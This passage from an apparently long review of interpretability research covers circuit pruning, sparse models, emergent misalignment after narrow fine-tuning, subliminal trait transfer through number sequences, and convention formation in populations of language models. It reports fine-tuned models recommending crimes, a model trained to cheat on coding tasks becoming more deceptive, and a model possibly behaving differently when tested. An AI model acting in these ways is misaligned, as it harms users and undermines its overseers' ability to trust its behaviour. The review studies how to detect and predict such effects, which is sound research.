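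In one test, Drori searched for a circuit that followed a nonsense rule. The real task was to predict the right pronoun, such as "she" after "when Rita went home". The nonsense rule was to predict "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with over 95% accuracy, compared with around 10 nodes for the real task. The network had never learned the nonsense rule, so the search must have built the circuit by choosing which nodes to switch off.

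Some nodes also changed meaning in the pruned network. One that was active on men's names in the full network was instead active on women's names, with the opposite sign.

The most serious problem was that many of the circuits failed on a new kind of prompt. In prompts like "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged", the right continuation is "her". Drori searched for circuits using only prompts in which the two people had different genders. On these prompts, a circuit can find the right pronoun by taking either the gender of the first name or the opposite of the second name's gender. Only the first rule works when both people have the same gender. The full network gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 on same-gender prompts, but many of the 77 successful searches found a circuit that was almost always wrong on them. The searches differed only in their random starting point and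 the order of the data.

Drori set deleted nodes to zero, because this gave smaller circuits, while Gao and colleagues set them to averages. He thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits, but would have added around 100 nodes to the one for the pronoun task. His results therefore do not show that the quotation circuit is wrong, and he stresses that they count against the pruning method, not against sparse training. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that, in early tests, their circuits did much worse when deleted nodes took values from other texts instead of an average.

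The factor of 16 is the claim that most needs checking, since it depends on the same kind of search in both models. Drori suggests repeating the comparison with a pruning method that optimises for faithfulness as well as size. Another researcher commenting on his post proposes deleting random or deliberately awkward subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, so that the search can't rely on deletions that happen to cancel out.

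### Few active neurons instead of few weights

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a model that keeps all its weights but allows only a few neurons to be active at a time. It has five layers and was trained on simple children's stories. Each MLP block has 8,192 neurons, and for every token it keeps the eight largest activations and sets the rest to zero. A dense model reached the same loss with 1,024 neurons per block, so the sparse model needed eight times as many, a much milder penalty than that of sparse weights.

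In a test of readability, a language model described each of 100 neurons based on the texts that activated it most, then used the description to predict which of 20 new texts would activate the neuron. Its predictions were right 87% of the time for the sparse model and 61% of the time for the dense model with the same loss. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

In the main example, the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98 after the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to". Eleven neurons are enough to keep 95% of that probability. Some respond to words such as "something", one to hunger, and others promote verbs or "eat" itself. When Korznikov and colleagues removed the eleven, 20% of the probability remained, so the circuit's necessity, as this report uses the term, is 80%. They report the 20% as completeness. The attention heads kept running throughout, so the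 circuit doesn't explain how information reached the last word.

They repeated the search on 15 more prompts. The results for five of the 16 show how much the circuits vary.

| Predicted word | Neurons needed to keep 95% | Share left when they are removed |
|---|---|---|
| eat | 11 | 20% |
| table | 19 | 1% |
| treasure | 12 | 61% |
| mirror | 3 | 91% |
| paper | more than 50 | not reported |

Three neurons are enough on their own to complete "She brushed her hair and looked in the" with "mirror", but removing them barely changes the network's prediction. The network evidently has other routes to the word, as GPT-2 does for names, so making neurons readable does not remove the problem of backup routes.

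### Compressing a readable layer

Researchers can also use a network with known, readable neurons to study how those neurons become unreadable. Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense block with 1,024 neurons to reproduce the outputs of their model's third MLP block, which has eight times as many. The error was about 8%.

They then recorded which dense neurons were active when each sparse neuron was, and the reverse. Eighty percent of a sparse neuron's signal fell on about 20 dense neurons, and each dense neuron drew 80% of its signal from about 150 sparse ones. In one example, the four sparse neurons with the most influence on a dense neuron dealt with body parts after "own", verbs after "they", words that follow "together", and expressions of time after "upon".

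Superposition predicts this, and the weights are also consistent with superposition. If a dense neuron combines many sparse ones, its weights should resemble a weighted average of theirs. The similarity was 0.60, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.15 when the researchers shuffled the pairings.

The figure of 150 is uncertain because two neurons can be active on the same word without one encoding the other. Korznikov and colleagues did not run their readability test on the compressed block, so nobody knows how far its score would have fallen. They also trained the block to copy a layer that already had thousands of separate features. The experiment shows that compression can mix readable features, but not that the neurons of ordinary language models became mixed this way.

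The known neurons can also be used to test the tools described earlier. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder on the same block, giving each the correct number of features. For each true neuron, they compared the vector it writes to the residual stream with the closest vector the tool had found. The average similarity was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.46 for the autoencoder. This favours the transcoders used in attribution graphs, but 0.71 is not very high for a test in which the transcoder could have found the right answer.

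### Do ordinary networks use the same algorithms?

Sparse networks would reveal little about the models people use if they solved tasks differently from dense ones. The bracket circuit is weak evidence that they don't. Long lists also misled dense models of similar ability, as would be expected if those models also tracked depth by averaging. But a small model could lose track of a long list for other reasons. A better test would be to find the depth signal inside the dense model and check that it weakens as the list grows, as Gao and colleagues did in the sparse model.

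Their bridges connect dense and sparse networks more directly. They trained a sparse model alongside a finished four-layer dense model. Before every attention and MLP block, one learned map translates the dense model's residual stream into the sparse model's, and another translates it back. Training penalises errors in translation. It also runs hybrids that start in one model and switch to the other partway through, and penalises differences between their output and the dense model's.

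With a bridge in place, researchers can choose a readable node in the sparse model and work out the corresponding change to the dense one:

change = strength × (activation wanted − actual activation) × the node's translation

The strength of each intervention runs from 0 to 1. For the quotation task, the team changed a node that records the type of quotation mark from double to single. Translated into the dense model, this change sharply raised the probability of a single closing mark. In the other experiment, the node recorded whether a line of code should end in a colon. The same procedure raised the probability of a colon, but less steeply.

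These two results show that the dense model has a direction for each property and uses it. Like any successful steering experiment, they do not show how the model computes the property or what later steps do with it. The bridges make it likely that the two models hold similar information at each layer, since the hybrids would otherwise fail, but a block in one model could compute its output by a different method. To show that the algorithms match, researchers would have to translate every step of a circuit and check that changing each one has the predicted effect on the next step in the dense model. Gao and colleagues call their results preliminary.

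Comparing lists of parts does not settle the question either. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and sparse versions of a transformer to choose the next step in short logical proofs. They compared the ten most important heads in the dense version with those in a version with 75% of its weights at zero. The overlap was 0.67, largely because many heads had tied scores and the ranking listed tied heads in the same fixed order for both models. With ties broken at random, the overlap was 0.03. Groups of connections overlapped by 0.16, about what would be expected by chance.

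Low overlap doesn't mean the algorithms are different, since different heads can do the same job in two networks. In one pair of examples from Sheng and Fu, both models followed roughly the same route from the text to the answer through different components. That is encouraging, but the shared route, in which attention selects something and MLP neurons turn it into an answer, fits many algorithms.

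Making an existing model sparser may be more practical than training a sparse one from scratch. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) trained finished models further with a penalty on attention between tokens, without any real loss in performance. Afterwards, OLMo-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, used only 0.44% of its possible attention links, while its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. Circuits in these models needed up to four times fewer heads and up to 100 times fewer connections.

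This method works on much larger models than training with sparse weights does, but the circuits belong to the model after the extra training, which may have changed how it does the task. Draye and colleagues illustrate this risk with two small transformers that add two-digit numbers. Both get the sum right, but the ordinary one spreads information about each digit across all the tokens, while the one trained with the penalty uses a few clear links. A correct explanation of the second network would therefore not explain how the ordinary one adds.

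## Narrow training that changes broad behaviour

Developers often fine-tune a finished language model, training it further on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose. This can change its behaviour far beyond that purpose. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers would not have been able to predict this from a circuit found in the original model, because fine-tuning changed the weights that the circuit describes.

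### Insecure code and its controls

Betley and colleagues trained models on about 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw. The models then praised dictators and recommended crimes, while models trained on secure code did not. The effect also largely disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for the flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as a course on security. The assistant's answers are identical in the two insecure datasets, so the request must matter as well as the code, perhaps because it changes what the answer implies about the assistant.

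The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) cites a rate of 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected, and 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

Fine-tuning on other kinds of bad data also changes behaviour broadly. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They asked the model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, and its first suggestion was to rob a bank. Fine-tuning on correct advice in the same fields had no such effect.

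But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found the effect consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. Stopping training earlier avoided it in most cases and kept over 90% of performance on the intended task. Nadaf fine-tuned a Qwen model with 14 billion weights on both insecure datasets. The plain version produced misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time and the educational version 4.5% to 8.0%, so the most important control in the original study failed in this model.

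### A feature for toxic characters

The OpenAI team looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder that had 2.1 million features. They measured how active each feature was on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning, and selected the 1,000 whose activity had risen most. They then added each of these to the original model's activations to see which ones made it misaligned, and kept the ten with the strongest effect.

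The most effective of the ten activates on quotations from morally dubious characters, and the team named it the "toxic persona" feature. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The average increase in its activation separated the misaligned models from the others without error among the models they examined.

The team suggests that GPT-4o learned to imitate many characters from its original training text. A reckless character is more likely to give bad advice, so training on bad advice strengthens that character, including its other habits. This would also explain the result of the educational control, since someone who supplies flawed code for a security course isn't necessarily a bad character.

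This account describes a single feature and its causal effect, along with nine weaker features, but not a circuit. The experiments do not show how the training data turns the feature up or how the feature then changes the answer, and the team says circuit-level work may be needed to find out.

Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, proposes instead that fine-tuning on insecure code erodes earlier safety training and lets older behaviour return. On one harmful sentence, a misaligned Qwen model's word probabilities resembled those of the version from before any alignment training. The OpenAI results count against the simplest form of this idea. A GPT-4o model with no safety training to lose was not broadly misaligned at first, but became so after the team fine-tuned it on bad advice.

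### Does all bad data lead to the same place?

If fine-tuning always strengthened the same character, different bad datasets should change the activations in similar ways. Soligo and colleagues (2025) found this in models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial and sports advice. For each model, they took the average difference between its activations on misaligned and aligned answers. The cosine similarities between these directions were mostly above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

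Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, repeated the comparison with more varied data and found that the directions were not always similar. In an OLMo model, the similarity was 0.77 between the directions for medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between those for medical advice and insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%, whereas removing the medical-advice direction lowered the rate to 1.3%.

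The format of the data seems to account for much of this. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad advice as code with the same content, the direction changed. Across their format experiments, the misalignment caused by training also dropped by an average of 52.5%. The shared direction is therefore better described as a direction for bad advice in conversational form than for misalignment in general.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, came closest to finding a circuit. They fine-tuned three copies of a Qwen model with three billion weights, each on one of the same three kinds of bad advice. They copied the output of one attention head at a time from each fine-tuned model into the original, and ranked 368 heads by how far this moved the activations towards the misaligned direction. Three heads were among the top five in all three models.

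The heads were tested by replacing each fine-tuned model's own top five with the original model's, then asking the modified model questions. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

| Training data | Fine-tuned model | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

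The heads clearly matter, although the test used only nine questions, with 16 answers to each. Some misalignment remained in every model, so the heads can't be its only source. Haseeb and Tahir acknowledge that they have not shown the circuit to be complete or minimal. They also don't say what the heads compute, so they have identified components but not the algorithm. Since all three datasets consist of advice, the same heads may not be responsible in a model trained on insecure code.

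### Forecasts and hindsight

Researchers found the toxic feature, the shared direction and the shared heads by examining models that were already misaligned, but once such a feature is known, it can give an early warning. In the OpenAI experiments, the toxic feature's activation rose noticeably when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the test questions still showed no misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared when 25% of the examples were bad for health advice and 75% for code. The feature's activation also rose in a model trained to cheat on programming tasks, which showed 0% misalignment on the main test but was more deceptive on others. Checking the feature is better than relying on the test questions alone, but it requires training the model first.

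Persona vectors can be used to forecast, before any fine-tuning, how much a dataset will strengthen a trait. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues (2025) computed a vector for evil by comparing a model's activations when instructed to be evil with its activations when instructed to be kind. They then measured how far the activations on a set of training data lay along this direction in activation space, and the score correlated with how much the trait increased after fine-tuning. The forecast relies on this correlation and does not require knowing the circuit that produces the behaviour.

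Li and colleagues predicted which questions a fine-tuned model would answer badly. They ran the original model on 822 questions and on the training prompts, then measured how far each question's activations were from the training prompts' average activations. The closer a question was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The average rank correlation was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) also found that activations from before fine-tuning could predict alignment scores afterwards.

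The correlation of −0.73 probably overstates how well one could predict a single answer. Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 questions, which removes much of the noise, and reported the result from the layer where the correlation was strongest. A more basic limit is that the distance depends only on the training prompts, so good medical advice in reply to the same prompts would give exactly the same distances. The method can therefore predict where misalignment will appear if the training causes any, but not whether the training will cause it.

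They also argue that their result refutes the persona explanation, because models that were only told to be evil did not show the same pattern, with an average correlation of −0.08. But that average covers models with very different results. The correlation was −0.66 in OLMo, about the same as after fine-tuning, and +0.69 in Gemma.

Nadaf tried to forecast the outcome from the first step of training. For each test question, the method calculates how much that step would raise the probability of a harmful answer relative to a harmless one. The calculated change correlated with the actual change up to 375 steps later, with r between 0.77 and 0.80. Nadaf attributes most of the correlation to how easily the model's answer to each question shifts under any training. The first steps on the plain and educational datasets both pushed towards harmful answers, and they differed by only about 7% of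 what they shared. So this forecast also gives more information about the questions than about which dataset is dangerous.

An intervention in the same study provides stronger evidence. Before fine-tuning, Nadaf had the model read the same answers twice, once as the words of a reckless speaker and once as those of a careful one. The differences in activations gave a small set of directions. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Because Nadaf found the directions before fine-tuning, the experiment tested a prediction about what the training would use.

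However, the model also no longer gave the bad advice it was being trained to give, so the intervention may have prevented it from learning to act as a reckless adviser at all. Removing the directions only after training eliminated about a third of the misalignment, so they seem to matter more for how the model learns the behaviour than for how the finished model produces it. The results come from one model, and they identify a set of directions rather than a circuit.

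### A preference passed on in numbers

All of these explanations assume that the training data contains something recognisably bad. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a model can pick up a trait from data in which no one would recognise it, and called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Tell a model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and have it continue sequences of numbers such as "378, 232, 489, 550".
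2. Discard any answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
3. Fine-tune a second model, the student, on the remaining sequences, without the instruction about cats.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student names cats more often than before. Misaligned behaviour can pass from teacher to student in the same way. Cloud and colleagues found the effect when the two models started from the same weights but not when they started from different ones, and they gave a mathematical argument for why shared starting weights would matter.

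The argument considers a single small training step. Let Δ be the change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J be the matrix that describes how each output on the number prompts responds to each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the original model's by about JΔ. A student with the original weights takes one step of size η towards the teacher's outputs, using the squared difference as its loss:

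student's change = η JᵀJΔ

To see how far this agrees with the teacher's change, multiply the two together:

Δ · (student's change) = η ‖JΔ‖²

The right-hand side is a squared length, so it can't be negative. If Δ was a small step in the direction that strengthens the trait fastest, the student's step cannot weaken the trait and will usually strengthen it slightly. The argument holds whatever the prompts are about.

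In a simple example, a teacher and a student are models with two weights, both starting at zero. Each model's output is the first weight times the first input plus the second weight times the second input. Training the teacher to give a higher output on the input (1, −1), which stands for a question about animals, changes its weights to (1, −1). This also raises the teacher's output on (2, 1), which stands for a number prompt, from 0 to 1. The student then takes a training step of size 0.1 towards the teacher's output on the number prompt, which changes the student's weights to (0.2, 0.1). The student's output on the animal question rises from 0 to 0.1, although it was not trained on that question.

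Now suppose the student starts with weights of (1, 0). Its output on the number prompt is 2, which is too high, so the same training lowers its weights by (0.2, 0.1) and its output on the animal question by 0.1. With a different start, training corrects differences unrelated to the trait, so the trait can move either way.

*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that the argument does not guarantee this agreement in later steps, once the student has moved away from the shared start. The argument also gives only the direction of the effect, not its size.

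### Transfer without a shared start

The argument explains why a shared start helps, but it doesn't rule out transfer without one. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, using small Pythia models that differ in starting weights, the order of their original training data, or both. They counted how often a student was more likely to name the teacher's animal than any student trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher.

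| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median gain among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of training data only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Some transfer occurred in every condition, far more often than chance, but it was mostly weak without shared starting weights. In OLMo models with one billion weights, sharing the starting weights helped no more than sharing the training data. Preferences also passed between Pythia and OLMo models. Transfer therefore doesn't require shared starting weights, though they help at least in Pythia.

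*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) describes the teacher as a nearly random network that turns a preference into arbitrary changes in its numbers, which only a student with the same structure can trace back. This would explain why shuffling the numbers destroyed most of the effect in Cloud and colleagues' experiments. It fits less well with the results of Tang and colleagues, who replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that preserved only how often each number occurred. This kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia but 5% to 36% in OLMo, so the signal does not always lie in the same property of the data.

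Studies of the student's internals have found simple causes, but again no full circuit. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that a single direction was necessary and sufficient for the transfer in the settings it tested. Nief and colleagues traced the effect in a Qwen model to the early MLP blocks at the word "Qwen", which appears in the model's default instructions. They fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small addition to each weight matrix without changing the matrix itself. Switching on these additions only at "Qwen" recovered most of the effect.

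They conclude that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA, because the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights directly. This conclusion seems too strong, since Tang and colleagues observed the effect in Pythia without LoRA.

These experiments limit what anyone can conclude from reading training data. When researchers used influence functions to list the examples that speed up the formation of induction heads, they could see the repetition in those examples. A reader would see nothing about cats in a list of influential number sequences. They might notice that certain numbers are unusually common, but would still need the model to find out which preference the numbers pass on. The same sequences can also have a large effect on one student and almost none on another, so their content alone cannot determine the outcome. For insecure code, the persona explanation relies on the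 bad intent that a reader can see in the data. It may well be right, but the fact that it seems plausible to a reader is weak evidence, because a network can learn from patterns that no reader would notice.

### From tested inputs to untested ones

Nief and colleagues fine-tuned one Qwen student model on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves. An instruction beginning "You are ChatGPT" preceded every training example. With that instruction, 97.9% of the student's answers to questions about animals mentioned wolves. With Qwen's default instruction, 0.9% did, compared with 8.9% before fine-tuning. A test that used only the default instruction would have missed the preference.

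Small changes to a question's wording can also affect how harmful the answers are. When Li and colleagues added one or a few random tokens to the end of the eight original questions, the average harmfulness of the answers to a question varied by 50 to 75 points on a 100-point scale. Distance from the training data had predicted differences between questions but could not predict these changes. A direction fitted to the fine-tuned model's scores on other questions predicted them better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75, but fitting it requires the fine-tuned model's answers.

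The difficulty is partly logical, because many different functions can match on any limited set of inputs and differ elsewhere. A description of what a network computes on tested prompts is therefore compatible with almost any behaviour on the rest. The modular addition network avoided this problem because researchers could test all of its inputs. An explanation of a language model must also claim that the same mechanism will operate on new inputs and that no other mechanism will take over. Ablations on the tested prompts don't directly support either claim.

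The wolf example suggests how understanding a model's internals could help with the first. If researchers know that the learned preference depends on particular words in the instructions, they can predict that it will appear with those words and disappear without them, and then test both cases. To do this, they need to find out what activates the mechanism, which they can't learn from a direction or a list of heads.

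The second claim is harder to support. Nadaf edited a model's weights to stop them from writing to directions linked to misalignment, then pushed the activations along those directions. The edited model became misaligned after a push of the same strength as the unedited model needed. When Nadaf extracted the directions again, about 97% of them lay in the space that the edit was supposed to have cleared. A test of the model's normal behaviour could easily have missed this. Searching for inputs and interventions that bring a behaviour back is therefore more informative than checking that it has gone, though a failed search doesn't prove that no such input exists.

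To test predictions about further training, researchers could forecast the effects of fine-tuning on many datasets, publish the forecasts, and then train the models. The datasets should include matched pairs, such as the plain and educational versions of insecure code, because a method can score well by recognising which questions' answers are easy to shift. They should also include number sequences from biased and unbiased teachers, to test whether the method detects anything that a careful reader of the data would miss.

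## Groups of language models: behaviour that no single model shows

Language models can influence each other without further training, because one model's output can become part of another's prompt. Their weights stay fixed, unlike those of the student models that picked up a preference for cats from number sequences.

The social behaviour of language models can mean two things. The first is how one model treats people, such as whether it flatters users or is biased against some of them. A flattering reply comes from one network responding to one prompt, so circuit methods could in principle explain it. For example, researchers could write pairs of prompts that differ only in the opinion the user expresses, and patch activations from the model's run on one prompt into its run on the other. The second is what a population of models does together over many exchanges. Examining one network's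 response to one prompt reveals only a small part of this behaviour.

### Agreeing on a name

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied the second kind using the naming game, an established way of studying how conventions form. The journal *Science Advances* published the work in 2025. A typical population had 24 agents, all copies of the same language model, each with its own record of past play. Each interaction works as follows:

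1. The program picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent gets a prompt with the rules and its last five interactions, including both players' choices and the points it scored.
3. Both agents choose a name, usually from a list of ten letters.
4. If the names match, each agent gains 100 points. If they differ, each loses 50.

The prompt describes a game between two players and doesn't mention a larger group. No points depend on whether the whole group agrees.

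With all four models tested, populations settled on a single name. The models were Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, each with 70 billion weights, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Llama 3 populations also agreed when they had 200 agents, and when they could choose from all 26 letters.

### A bias that appears after two failures

All the letters are equally good as conventions, but some won much more often than others. To find out why, the researchers reduced the choice to two letters, Q and M, and compared the final outcomes with the first choices of agents that had no memory.

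| Model | Agents choosing M with no memory | Populations settling on M, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 |
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 |

None of the first choices differed significantly from an even split. The collective bias is very clear in the Llama models but less clear in Claude, because a fair coin tossed 40 times would give a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time.

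A hypothetical run with four agents shows how the bias can arise. It uses the probabilities that Flint Ashery and colleagues measured for Llama 3.1.

| Interaction | Pairs | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A with B, C with D | Q | M | Q | M |
| 2 | A with D, B with C | M | Q | M | Q |
| 3 | A with C, B with D | M, 55% likely | M, 85% likely | M, 55% likely | M, 85% likely |

Both pairs fail in the first interaction. After one failure, Llama 3.1 nearly always switches to its partner's letter, so all four agents probably switch. They now have new partners, and both pairs fail again. Up to this point the agents have chosen each letter equally often.

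The model does not treat the letters alike, since B goes back to M 85% of the time and A goes back to Q only 45% of the time. On average, 2.8 of the four agents now choose M. B and D have a 72% chance of matching on M, and after a match the model nearly always repeats the successful letter.

In the real data, the probability of choosing M by the third interaction averaged 56% across the eight most common histories. As M becomes more common, agents match on it more often, which reinforces its lead. Such a preference can develop without instruction training. A version of Llama 3.1 without it had no initial preference between two random strings but favoured one of them by the second interaction.

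The claim that the agents are individually unbiased therefore holds only when they have no memory. A researcher could find the asymmetry by giving a single agent the right invented history, but testing one agent would not reveal how often each history occurs in a group. After one interaction, for example, averaging over all possible histories gives M a probability of 48.7%, which would slightly favour the wrong letter as the eventual winner.

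### How many agents it takes to change the convention

The researchers then tested how stable the conventions were. They started with populations that remembered only one letter and added committed agents, which always chose the other letter.

| Model | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |
| Llama 3 | 6 of 48 (13%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
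| Llama 3.1 | 10 of 24 (42%) | 0 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |

Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q without any committed agents. In a Llama 2 population, committed agents had to be a two-thirds majority to overturn M. Experiments with people have found a threshold of about 25%.

These thresholds are specific to the experiment. Llama 3 agents remembered three interactions instead of five. The other populations had to change within a fixed period, so a smaller minority might have succeeded with more time.

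### Do the models recognise the game?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models' training data may have included descriptions of such games. They described the game to 14 models and asked what it resembled. Most models identified it as a coordination game and gave repeating a successful choice as the best move. The agents might therefore be reproducing published findings. Barrie and Törnberg also argue that the game's update rule favours the last name that matched, which makes agreement unsurprising.

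Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, asked models whether they were playing against one player or a population, and every answer was one player. If agents stuck with the first name that worked, different pairs would settle on different names and the group would never agree. The update rule also treats all names alike, so it cannot explain why M wins.

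The reply is convincing about the bias. Knowing the game might explain why agents repeat successes, but not why Llama 3.1 favours M after certain failures. Interpretability could help answer the separate question of whether the models recognise the game. Barrie and Törnberg suggest using sparse autoencoders for this, though they are unsure it would work. If researchers found a feature for coordination games, they could suppress it and see whether the agents still converged.

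### What a circuit account of one agent would add

For the version with two names, researchers already have a complete description of what an agent does. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, point out that an agent can have only a limited number of histories. Each past interaction has four possible outcomes, since each player chose one of two names. With up to five remembered interactions, the total is

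1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365

Researchers tabulated each model's probability of choosing each name for all 1,365 histories. Simulations based on this table closely matched games played by the actual models.

A complete circuit account would explain why the table contains those probabilities. For example, it might show how the model represents Q and M and why it responds differently when their roles are reversed. It could also give a short description of the algorithm, so that nobody would have to measure every entry. With ten names there are just over ten billion possible histories, too many to test one by one.

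However, the circuit account would not specify the size of the group. Llama 3.1 agents with no memory prefer "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more tend to settle on "gay". The agents have the same weights whatever the size of the population, so the weights alone cannot explain the change. To predict the outcome, a researcher also needs to know how many agents there are, who meets whom and what has happened so far.

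One could conclude that interaction history and network structure carry the explanation. The obvious reply is that a circuit still computes every choice, and that history affects an agent only through its prompt. An equation that Flint and colleagues use for very large populations shows how the two fit together:

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j)

Here x_k is the share of agents with history k, and the left side is how fast that share changes. P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent with history i will have history k after meeting an agent with history j. The product x_i x_j is how often such meetings occur when any agent can meet any other.

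The model's circuits affect only P, but changing them can change the outcome. For example, Flint and colleagues found that when populations of models chose between "her" and "his", Phi-4 and QwQ-32B settled on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 settled on "his", although all four models had nearly the same initial preferences. A good explanation of the group therefore needs to include both the agents' responses and the pattern of their meetings. In terms of Marr's levels, we could say that the group follows an algorithm of its own and individual language models implement its steps.

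### The same agents on different networks

In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) kept the agents' probability tables fixed and changed who meets whom, to isolate the effect of the network. They simulated between 1,000 and 100,000 agents.

Populations of 100,000 agents, choosing between "she" and "he" with GPT-4o's probabilities, always settled on "she" when any agent could meet any other. When each agent had only four fixed contacts, they always settled on "he". An account of GPT-4o's circuits alone could not predict both results. Such reversals were rare, though. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs on every contact network.

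The network also affected whether a group agreed at all. Llama 3.1 populations choosing between "young" and "old" never agreed when any agent could meet any other, but always agreed when each agent had four fixed contacts. The effect disappeared when the researchers reshuffled the contacts before every interaction, so the agents needed repeated contact with the same neighbours. The equation above would not predict this effect, because it assumes that the histories of agents who meet are unrelated.

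Committed agents had the most influence when they had many contacts. On the most uneven network, the median share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention was 3% when they held the best-connected positions, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they had the fewest contacts.

Passaro and colleagues found that the effect of the network connecting the agents also depends on the model. With committed agents placed at random, the median share needed to overturn the stronger convention in Phi-4 populations was 29% when any agent could meet any other, but 13% when each had four contacts. For Llama 3.1, limiting agents to four contacts raised the share from 24% to 31%.

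A similar problem arises when researchers measure an agent's behaviour in one setting and use it to predict behaviour in another. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026), agents decide whether to share a post after learning how many of the accounts they follow have shared it. The paper measured this response in agents that follow 155 accounts and applied it to agents that follow fewer. Assuming that the response depends on the number of sharers leads to a prediction of almost no spread beyond the agents who start with the post. Assuming that it depends on the fraction leads to a prediction of too much spread in 8 of 11 cases. Predictions are accurate when the response is measured separately for each number of accounts followed. An explanation of one agent therefore has to hold for the inputs that its network produces.

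### Can anyone predict a group without running it?

A more general objection is that no explanation of the parts will give a shortcut to the result. *The limited upside of interpretability*, a forum essay from late 2022, bases this objection on computational irreducibility. A system is computationally irreducible if nobody can predict its future state without going through the intermediate steps. Astronomers can calculate the Earth's position far in the future without simulating every moment in between, but ecologists generally can't predict an ecosystem this way.

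The essay argues that an advanced AI system interacting with its environment will probably be irreducible too. If so, the most efficient way to predict its behaviour is to run it in that exact environment, and detailed knowledge of its circuits will not help much. Simplified models may still give reliable predictions, but only about limited aspects of the behaviour, just as physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without tracking each molecule. The essay is about a single system, but the argument extends to groups, because each agent is part of the others' environment.

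A commenter on the essay replies that circuits might support this kind of limited prediction. Nobody can predict every move of the chess program AlphaZero without running it, but someone who roughly understands how it works can predict that it will win. Researchers might similarly discover that a model checks whether it is being tested and behaves differently when it is.

The naming game supports the reader's view, at least for simple groups. The equation for large populations predicts which word will win without following individual agents. Solving it still requires step-by-step calculation, but sometimes a shorter calculation shows that only one of the two conventions is stable. Chance matters more in small groups, so even running the game once doesn't show how the next run will end. GPT-4o populations choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 63% of runs at the smallest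 population size shown and in every run at the largest.

It is much less clear whether such shortcuts exist for agents that write long messages and use tools. These agents have too many possible histories to list, and nobody has shown that a simple average describes the agents well. The essay's argument makes this difficulty plausible but does not rule out a useful shortcut.

### Changing activations during a game

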